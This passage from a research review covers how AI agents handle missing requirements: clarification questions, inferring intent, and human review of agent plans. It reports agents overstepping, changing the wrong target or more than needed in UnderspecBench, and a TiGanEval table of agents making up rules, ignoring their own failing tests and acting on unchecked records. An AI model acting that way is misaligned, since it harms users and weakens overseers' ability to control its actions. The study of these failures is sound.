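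The researchers suggest that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the material the agent works from. When they left answerability out of the training, the agent solved only 24.4% of the reports, barely more than with no questions. But the agent solved 29.6% with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were answerable just as rarely, so clutter is probably not the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the first good answers contain most of what matters.

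Pu and colleagues' experiment with available and busy users also suggests diminishing returns from asking more questions. With a user ready to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs and gained 25.6 points on its partial-credit score. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the 124 asked of the busy user.

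An agent can reduce the burden on the user by looking for answers before it asks questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked an average of 4.0 questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and obtained only slightly more information.

Combining questions saves time but can make them harder to answer. Li and colleagues count how many exchanges an agent needs to settle each missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder, which tended to put several questions into one message, needed 1.49 exchanges on average, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which asked piecemeal, needed 2.40. Pu and colleagues, however, treat compound questions as a fault. Their language-model judge found problems with question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, and compound questions were the most common problem across models.

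### Whether models notice that something is missing

An agent that is required to ask questions can recover a good deal, but in ordinary use it must first notice that information is missing. Another experiment in *Ambig-SWE* mixed full and incomplete reports and made questions optional. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the incomplete reports and asked unnecessary ones for 8% of the full reports. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every detail, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and with the stronger prompts Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for more than 90% of the reports, whether or not anything was missing.

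Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which models had incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt encouraged questions by warning that the task "may be missing critical information" and telling the models to use the tool. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, which is late to ask about a missing goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but the label is odd because every task had something missing and the model asked in only about half of its sessions.

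Pu and colleagues used tasks from the same office benchmark and found much higher rates of asking, at 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ so much that a result from one test is a poor guide to how often a model will ask elsewhere.

How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own agent, Codex, but in only 10.5% inside another agent program, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option.

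Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, measures what agents do when they guess. It has 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, based on real incidents and documented tool behaviour. The researchers wrote each task in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in all. The versions vary in how clearly the request states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained or a shared system. A program compares the system before and after the run to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to. There is no simulated user, so the run ends if the agent stops to ask a question.

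Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Ji and colleagues' abstract gives this range as if it covered all runs, but the range for all runs is 27.0–46.3%, because agents often asked or stopped instead of acting. The difference matters for judging the value of questions. OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 both crossed a boundary in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-V4 acted in 83% of its runs and asked in 1.7%, while Haiku 4.5 acted in 48% and asked in 44.5%, so DeepSeek-V4 crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs and Haiku 4.5 in 27.0%. Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks correctly (21.4%, compared with 36.8% for DeepSeek-V4), although in real use, answers to its questions would have allowed it to finish some of the others.

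An unclear target hurt results the most. When the request named a unique target, agents did what the user wanted and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0%) as when it would not (65.5%). Under the value-of-information rule, they should ask more readily when more is at stake.

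Trinh and colleagues' tasks require several good questions. Each of their 300 database and software tasks has three to five gaps, and the agent has to resolve all of them to succeed. They score *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and *precision*, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Their main score, Ask-F1, combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

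An agent that resolves 80% of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a precision of only 8% and scores 14.5%.

With all the information supplied, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5–39%. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Part of the drop occurs because even a moderate rate of missed questions makes a model fail most tasks that depend on several of them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its chance of resolving each gap were independent, it would resolve all the gaps in a four-gap task 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual score was 39.3%.

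*CONTRA* (2026) tests coding agents running on more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents that were simply told to ask when necessary often failed to ask questions that the task required. So did agents using *Ask or Assume*, a method by Edwards and Schuster (2026) that also lets the model decide whether to ask. *CONTRA*'s own method does better by first searching for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves and then discarding those that are redundant or irrelevant.

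### Training a model to know when to ask

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much a clarification question helps by comparing what happens with and without it. Rewarding a model for good results does not by itself teach it which questions helped, because it might have succeeded without asking. They stop a conversation at some point and continue it several times from there. In some continuations, the agent first asks about a particular item, such as the latest acceptable arrival time for a flight. In others, it carries on as it normally would and may still ask a question. The simulated user wants the same thing every time. The value of the question is the average score after asking minus the average score after carrying on.

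A small model, the controller, learns to predict this difference from the conversation so far. The agent learns from the same scores how to choose questions and use the answers. After training, the controller rates the candidate questions and asks the best one if its predicted value is above zero. It repeats this until no question meets that threshold.

The value of a question can change as the agent improves. Suppose the sales agent at first guesses that "Q1" means a calendar quarter and succeeds in five runs out of ten, but succeeds in nine out of ten when it asks. The value of asking is then 0.4. If the agent later learns to open last year's report and succeeds in nine runs out of ten without asking, the value falls to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller during training. When they froze it after an initial round, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across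 six test settings.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it had the highest average score in all ten of their settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. It correctly judged whether a request was vague or complete 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Several other leads were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support. When the researchers instead steered training towards questions that revealed the most about the user, the model scored lower on airline and telecom support than it did without such steering. An informative answer, such as the manager's choice of font, may not improve the result.

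In a set of requests with missing information, the trained agent still settled every missing point in only 34.9% of cases, though it gave the right final answer in 48.4%.

### What simulated users leave out

Huang and colleagues' method needs a user who will go through the same conversation several times with the same goal, which is hard to arrange with real people. They acknowledge that it has not yet been shown to work with real users.

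Simulated users are easier to consult than people in other ways. They answer at once and do not lose patience, whereas a person may be unavailable for an hour or stop answering carefully after several questions. These tests therefore measure the benefit of an answer much better than the burden of giving it. Pu and colleagues say they did not account for the user's time, and Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues concede that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

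The simulated user also knows the answer, because the researchers removed a fact from the task and gave it to the simulated user. A real user may never have decided what they want on that point. Simulated users are rarely mistaken, but even a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the reason to ask when the agent is already fairly sure.

A person would be more helpful than a simulated user in some respects. Trinh and colleagues' simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to anything that does not match a gap on its list. A person asked a clumsy question about date formats might realise what the agent was confused about and mention the fiscal year.

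The gaps in the requests are artificial as well. Real reports that lack something important often still include code, error messages or steps to reproduce the problem. GPT-4o's summaries in *Ambig-SWE* leave these out more often. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their requests sounded, and the average was 4.12 out of 5, close to the 4.25 for real questions from a programming forum. However, a request can sound natural without omitting what people tend to omit.

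Pu and colleagues' procedure also filters out one type of misreading. If they remove the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, every agent may carry out the shorter request correctly. They treat such a request as a new task and discard it, because marking the agents down would be unfair. Among the office tasks, they discarded 18 of 233 candidates. If every agent took the manager's "Q1" to mean January to March, they would discard the sales report task too.

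## Requirements that the user does not know

The sales manager knows when the company's fiscal year begins and would recognise "January to March" as a mistake. Restatements, plan previews and clarification questions rely on the user having this kind of knowledge. A user who does not fully understand the task may confirm a reading that leaves out something the task needs.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the response was lost. If the agent adds the module as requested, the shop will charge many customers twice.

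Suppose the agent first writes, "When a payment times out, I will submit it again." The user would confirm this, since it is what they asked for. Asking how many times to retry would not help either. The user surely wants to charge each customer only once, so the agent has misread the intent, but the user cannot see this without knowing what the logs contain.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

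Liu and colleagues define three sets of requirements. The *true requirements* are the conditions the finished work must meet, which the project fixes before the agent starts. In this example, one is that the shop charges each order exactly once. The *stated requirements* are those in the user's instruction, which reflect what the user understands so far and may be mistaken. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's working estimate of the true ones, so they closely match its reading of the task.

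An agent can find the true requirements by two routes. On the *user-mediated route*, the agent delivers work that goes visibly wrong, and the user learns from this and gives a new instruction. On the *agent-driven route*, the agent finds the requirement itself by reading files and running experiments. Only the agent-driven route can prevent the double charges. If the agent restates the task and asks the user to confirm it before investigating, it uses neither route, because the user has seen no consequences and the agent has nothing new to show.

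### How much agents find for themselves

To measure this ability, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check. AI agents converted fully specified tasks into versions with a partial instruction, and human experts checked that an agent could infer every requirement from evidence in the project. In 39% of tasks, the partial instruction covers none of the five requirements; in 50% it covers one, and in 11% it covers two.

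The agent can question a simulated user. Unlike the simulated users in most earlier tests, this one does not know the missing facts and may reply "I do not know". The agent can make up to four submissions. If one fails, the user learns of one consequence, such as a duplicate charge, and writes a new instruction.

The researchers tested twelve models in three conditions. In the *literal* condition, the prompt told the agent to do only what the user asked. In the *partial* condition, the agent received the same instruction, but the prompt described the user's messages as evidence that might be incomplete or wrong. In the *full* condition, the instruction gave all five requirements and the agent could submit only once. Four small models succeeded on at most 15.6% of tasks even with full instructions. The table shows how often the other eight met all five requirements.

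| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
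| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, the success rates of these eight models fell by 53 to 67 points when the instruction was partial. This measure is strict, since missing one requirement fails the whole task. The average share of requirements met fell by less, 23 to 43 points. That share was 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one, or about one or two more requirements per task, so the agents inferred some of what was missing. Liu and colleagues did not test human engineers on the partial instructions, so it is hard to judge how much better an agent could reasonably do.

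The models did worse on research tasks. With a partial instruction, they met 30–66% as many requirements as with a full one, compared with 56–81% on software tasks. A missing software requirement often causes a visible failure when the agent runs the program, but a missing research requirement, such as a control condition, may cause no error.

Feedback helped mainly with the problems that users reported. The eight models met 37–59% of reported requirements by the next submission, but met at most 18% of the remaining ones before the user raised them. Users also described the consequences of breaking a rule rather than the rule itself. In one task, the user reported that a program had not released its network connection after a response ended. The full rule also covered responses that failed or that the program abandoned partway, so an agent could fix the reported case and still break the rule.

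### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, including some by the small models, and gave each one main cause.

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and kept to it, although the project documented a different one | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
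| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

They describe the first five causes, which cover 72 runs, as failures to use evidence rather than failures of execution. This division is debatable, because an agent that ignores a violation in its own test results may have understood the requirement but done the work badly.

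Having the agent state how it understood the task would help with some of these failures more than others. If the agent wrote down the rule it had made up, someone who knew the project's documentation could correct it. But if the agent had adopted a user's mistaken belief, that user would probably confirm it.

### A plan that nobody reviewed

Liu and colleagues also tested whether planning first would help. The agent could read files, run experiments and question the user, but could not edit anything until it had written a plan. It then carried out the plan and submitted once.

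| Model | Requirements met, without and with planning | Success, without and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% → 45.9% | 3.1% → 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% → 55.3% | 21.9% → 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% → 55.0% | 25.0% → 21.9% |

GPT-5.6-Luna's small gain may be due to chance, because its score without planning had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three repeated evaluations. The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task.

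The test shows that having to write a plan did not make the agents find the missing requirements. No person reviewed these plans, so the test does not show that human review fails. An engineer who had worked on payment systems might have noticed that a plan for the retry module never checked for an earlier charge, even if the person who asked for the module missed it.

### How often real instructions fall short

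TiGanEval's tasks all have missing requirements by design. To see how common this is in practice, Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

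The abstract says that the agent could have inferred these "from the project itself", but the annotators also counted evidence from earlier in the session, including errors and results from the agent's own work. So if the agent had stated its reading of the task before starting work, it would probably have included fewer than 52% of them.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, reports a second annotation of 100 SWE-chat sessions, all with more than eight turns. In 47 sessions, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The agent followed it literally in 22 of these and recognised and dealt with the gap in 9. In the other 16, it asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem.

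In one of their examples, a user sees an error about a missing Python module and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The computer already has the package, but the program runs in a Python environment that does not include it. The agent could ask which version to install and get a clear answer, but the error would remain.

### Showing the user what the agent found

An agent can avoid some of these problems by including what it has found when it states how it understands the task. For the retry module, it could write, "The logs show that most timed-out payments went through. Before retrying, I will check whether we have already charged the order." The user did not know what was in the logs but can easily judge this proposal.

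This works only if the agent looks for such evidence and reports it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act. For each assumption behind the action, the agent must have seen that it holds, have the user's answer about it, or tell the user about it while the action can still be undone.

In one test, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search shows one reservation but gives a count of two. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 36 earlier models acted on the record they could see in 54% of runs, although most could report the count when asked separately. In another test, 12 earlier models acted when they could undo the action, and 11 of them mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

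Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second record and never acted. But when the search showed one record and no sign of another, they acted in 93–100% of runs. The payment logs resemble this case, because nothing in the user's request indicates there is something to look for.

Writing down the user's assumptions may help the agent as well as the user. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do things such as delete a folder that contained one item. Across 27 earlier models, agents acted in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said that the folder was empty, which gave them a claim to check. Ruan and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6-Sol to infer what the user believed before proposing a solution. Across 390 constructed scenarios, its average solution score rose from 24.4 to 37.5 out of 100, whereas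 ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 26.0.

There is also some evidence that people benefit from seeing new considerations. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that asks programmers yes-or-no design questions, with arguments and links to the relevant code. Fourteen programmers did one task with the tool and one with Claude Code. Nine said that the tool raised points they had not considered. When the programmers later described the rules their programs followed, 4.7% of the rules they gave were wrong after using the tool, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. These error rates measure how well the programmers understood their programs, not whether they had chosen the right rules.

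The questions did not always make people think. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because the tool pointed out that the existing code already had that limit. Evidence from a project can lead users to keep a rule they might have wanted to change.

A list of findings also leaves out whatever the agent missed. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved explicit rules from an old system to a new one but overlooked rules hidden in optional parameters and configuration values. One of these stopped users from deleting certain codes. A list of the rules the agent had found would have looked reasonable without it. In TiGanEval, the eight stronger models missed an average of 1.5 to 2.9 of the five requirements on their first submission,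 and most of these were probably missing from their readings of the task too.

A person also cannot check every assumption in a large project. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that used AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel, in which the researchers found it infeasible to review them all. When work stalled, they started a fresh agent and asked it to explain the project's status, its problems and a plan. This often revealed the assumption that was blocking progress.

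Showing consequences instead of a list of assumptions may also help. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends tracing what would follow from each interpretation, and suggests showing people counterexamples before the agent's recommendation so they can form their own judgement. For the retry module, the agent could show one timed-out order that the customer had already paid for, and what a second payment request would do.

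### Intent that forms during the work

Sometimes neither the user nor the project has the answer, because the user has not yet decided. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants an essay with a "unique" tone but cannot say what kind. They realise that they want something personal but restrained only after seeing some drafts that are too emotional and others that are too distant.

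Kim and colleagues trained models with a simulated user whose wishes run from broad to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The user can express only the wishes it has already discovered. It discovers a more specific one when the model asks about it directly or shows a suitable example, and several examples that nearly fit can also help. On creative writing, the best of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for helping the user discover wishes, compared with 39.0 for the same model with only a prompt. CollabLLM, an earlier model trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored 37.3, slightly below the 38.2 of the model it was based on. The simulation's design partly produces this result, because its users cannot answer open questions about wishes they have not discovered.

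In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models was one person. Some participants thought the questions the prompted model asked before the writing began were a waste of time.

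*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify the task before it starts work. A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" and gradually reveal that they want a toy excavator. When the model decides it is ready to start, the researchers check which of 15 possible tasks it ranks first. With vague opening requests, 14 models ranked the correct task first in an average of 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, which may have lowered their scores.

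In a shopping test with more specific opening requests, people playing the assistant identified the product in 48% of 50 sessions, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. This suggests the models were worse at drawing out information than at interpreting it, although the test covered only five products.

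The user's goal in this test is fixed from the start, although the user reveals it gradually. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the vague condition with real people, because their human users described tasks they had already completed. The results therefore provide little evidence about users who change their minds.

When people can discover a requirement only by using a product, a rough version of the product may be more useful than a detailed restatement of the task. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), which describes building a grading system with AI, distinguishes these requirements from those that developers can specify in advance, such as compliance rules. On the project's third day, a feature that followed its specification exactly caused the first incident. The developer was also the user and the subject expert, so the problem was not miscommunication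 between user and developer.

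## Experiments with people who review plans and restatements

The sales manager may know that the fiscal year begins in July, but still has to notice if the agent's plan says "1 January to 31 March". *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on how well people judge an agent's plans. It analyses results from 248 people recruited online, who each used a GPT-3.5 assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment.

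The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could first edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, and the others could not. Within each half, the assistant carried out the plan by itself for some participants, while the rest approved or changed each action. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

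### Trust in good and flawed plans

He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was perfect (the researchers rated it 5 out of 5) and three for which it was flawed (rated lower). Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. *Calibrated trust* is the share of answers in which they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Someone who trusts every plan scores 1 on the perfect plans and 0 on the flawed ones.

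The ranges in the table run from the lowest group average to the highest.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Calibrated trust | Plan quality, unedited → edited | Correct outcomes, unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% → 66–75% |
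| TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% → 36–52% |
| Alarm | None | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% → 75–82% |
| Flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% → 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% → 3–22% |

In the two groups that could not edit, everyone judged the same six plans. On average, they trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the perfect ones, so their answers did not distinguish flawed plans from perfect ones.

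The measure is sometimes too harsh, because it compares people's trust with the researchers' rating of the plan rather than with the outcome. On the credit card task, the assistant got the right result in 78% of runs when nobody edited the plan or supervised the actions, but the measure counts people who trusted that plan as wrong. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, because its unedited plan failed every time, yet 80–89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

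None of the three flaws was a misreading of the goal. The currency plan put both transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Participants could spot this flaw only if they remembered that rule from the tutorial. The sales manager would need no such technical knowledge to object to "January", so these scores may understate how well people notice misreadings.

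The trip to Japan is a closer parallel. Its plan was perfect, but when carrying it out the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People who approved each action could compare the itinerary with the request and change it. Only 22–23% of them ended up with a correct trip, compared with 3–6% of those who let the assistant work alone. Most of the people approving actions either let the wrong itinerary through or failed to correct it.

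### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan, where splitting one step in two solved the problem, but lowered the average quality of the TV repair plan and of all three perfect plans. A perfect plan's rating can only fall, but on the alarm task the edits also led to significantly fewer correct outcomes.

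From the study's totals, we can estimate that editing spoiled at least 27 of the 363 perfect plans that editors started with, or 7%. Participants who could not edit had 381 perfect plans, and all participants together ended up with 717, which leaves 336 for the editors. The editors spoiled more than 27 if they also brought any flawed plans up to the top rating.

We can use these figures as rough values in the earlier model of checking if we treat a flawed plan like a misreading. On the currency task, editing rescued about 12% of runs that would otherwise have failed. If a review corrects 12% of flawed plans and spoils 7% of good ones, it prevents more failures than it causes only when more than about 37% of plans are flawed. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of editing, since editing did not clearly help with the other two flawed plans.

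Across all six tasks, the assistant succeeded in 54% of runs when people neither edited nor supervised, 56% when they did both, 53% when they only supervised, and 47% when they only edited. He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from editing or supervision. Editing affected how mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating people found the work, and the groups that were more involved generally reported a higher workload. Editors were less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which ones to trust. One participant found the planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers did not report how long people spent reviewing.

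Some of these results are dated. Even with a perfect plan, GPT-3.5 got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, and in nearly half of those it produced no valid action. Current agents rarely fail this way, and they can usually carry out several actions for one step of a plan. However, better models may not make their readers more careful. He and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request, and plans from newer models have the same qualities.

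### A restatement made from the code

A restatement is more informative when it describes what the system has done with the request. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet add-in that turns a request into Python code, runs the code and shows the result. A program translates the code into short numbered instructions, which the user sees instead of the code and can edit and submit as a new request.

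One of their tasks was to find how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. The add-in sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. Rephrasing the request would not have revealed this mistake, but the add-in's instructions began by selecting rows where the column "Host City" was New Orleans. One participant described seeing the mistake immediately and redirecting the add-in to the "Winner" column. A restatement must be more specific than the request to expose a misreading, and instructions made from the code tend to be, because the code has to name a column.

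The researchers compared this version with one that instead advised users on how to write a good request, for example by breaking the task into steps. Twelve people used each version for three data-analysis tasks, and everyone finished all three. The group with restatements took longer on average (about 33 minutes versus 28) and needed more attempts on the third task (4.5 versus 2.4), but these differences were not statistically significant. The two groups gave similar ratings for workload and usability.

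The benefit of the restatement was in how people recovered from failures. The third task was to find houses that met three criteria, and the add-in often applied only one or two of them. People who saw the restatement were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it. Over the whole study, they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the group that saw no restatement. That group more often discarded a result that was partly right.

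Participants saw the restatement and the result together, so we cannot tell how many would have caught the wrong column before the code ran. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues also did not measure how often people changed an instruction that was already right. The times are only a rough guide, because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

### Explanations of database queries

People who query a database in ordinary language face a similar problem, because a model converts their question into SQL, a database language that many of them cannot read. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes an experiment in which 26 people at a US university repaired queries that models had got wrong. Nine were new to SQL, ten had some knowledge of it and seven were experienced. Each person had 45 minutes and completed 22 queries on average. For each query, they received one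 of four kinds of help, chosen at random.

| Help | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the query and its result | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation with intermediate results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot that proposes corrections | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. On easy queries, people took 32 seconds with no help and 56 to 96 seconds in the other three conditions.

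These figures measure repairs, and a person can notice an error without being able to fix it. Most participants said the step-by-step explanations helped them find errors, but half said the explanations did not help them make repairs. The tool let users replace one column or value with another from a menu, but they had to write the SQL themselves if the query needed an extra clause. This matters less with a current agent, because a manager who notices the wrong quarter can say "fiscal quarters" and let the agent fix it.

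Both the explanations and the intermediate results helped people. Someone can sometimes judge the result of a step even if they cannot judge a description of it. One participant realised that something was wrong when they saw that part of a query had returned no rows.

The comparison is weakened because the researchers counted a query as one without help whenever the participant ignored the help offered. Experienced users ignored the step-by-step explanations about half the time, and the others only about 15% of the time, so the queries were no longer randomly divided between the groups. Every query was also wrong, and the participants' job was to repair it. A manager reviewing an agent's reading of a task does not know whether it contains an error, and usually it doesn't. The experiment therefore cannot show how often an explanation would alert someone who was not already looking for a mistake,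 or how often it would lead them to change a correct query.

### Assumptions and tests that people can reject

One specific claim may be easier to judge than a whole plan. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built two tools that list the assistant's assumptions for the user to edit (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). One shows the assumptions behind each step next to the code for that step. The other first lists the assumptions for the whole task, grouped by data column, and then gives an editable plan and the code. In the sales report, the assumed dates would appear under "order date", where the manager could change them.

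In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared these tools with a chat assistant that completed the whole task and took corrections afterwards. They reported that people felt more in control with the editable versions but did not perform better.

Another approach is to turn the model's reading of the task into examples. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool in which a language model suggests tests along with its code. The developer accepts or rejects each test depending on whether it fits what they want. A follow-up, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), studied Python developers who used this method to evaluate generated code, looking at correctness, time and cognitive load.

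For the sales report, the tool could show the manager a test in which an order placed on 15 August counts towards Q1. The manager would say yes, which rules out calendar quarters, without having to read a plan or know any SQL. But a test only helps if the two readings give different answers. An order from 15 May is outside Q1 under both, so the manager's answer would not show which reading is right. The tool therefore has to identify both readings before it can choose a useful test, and agents have the same difficulty with clarification questions.

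### Plans that show their assumptions

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a plan format for current coding agents that combines several of these ideas. Each plan lists its assumptions and the evidence for them, and marks any assumption the agent found no evidence for in the code. It also lists the main decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected, and criteria for judging the finished work. The format folds away most of the technical detail. Developers can reject an assumption or comment on any part of the plan.

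Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with WAYPOINT and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the WAYPOINT plan, compared with 8.2 minutes for the ordinary one. These times include waiting for the agent to make revisions.

The developers used the extra time to comment on more important matters. They corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times with WAYPOINT and 7 times with the ordinary plan mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with WAYPOINT and 6 times without it. They made fewer requests about how the plan was presented (7 versus 12). They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions, with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 versus 3.1.

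These results do not show that the developers noticed more misreadings. Felder and colleagues planted no errors in the plans, and many comments asked for things that were not in the original request, such as a 30-day limit for deleted bookmarks. The developers scored about the same on a short quiz about the code and the plan, but they were more willing to let the agent carry out the WAYPOINT plan (3.9, compared with 3.4). That confidence did no harm if the plans were sound, but participants in the study by He and colleagues were also willing to trust plans that were certain to fail.

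The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans, and ran another 16 agents with no plan. All 48 programs passed the tests of the required behaviour, so plan review could not have improved the results on those tests. But the tests did not cover everything, and one agent passed them despite omitting the web and mobile changes in its plan. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 traceable requests that developers had added to WAYPOINT plans, compared with 11 of 18 for the ordinary plans. The plan format may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two workflows also differed in how the agent did the work.

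### Reviewing the plan or the finished work

Before building WAYPOINT, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, who divided their attention between plans and results in different ways. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without much thought. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another hardly looked at the finished code because the plan had already shown what it would contain. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One of these five found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

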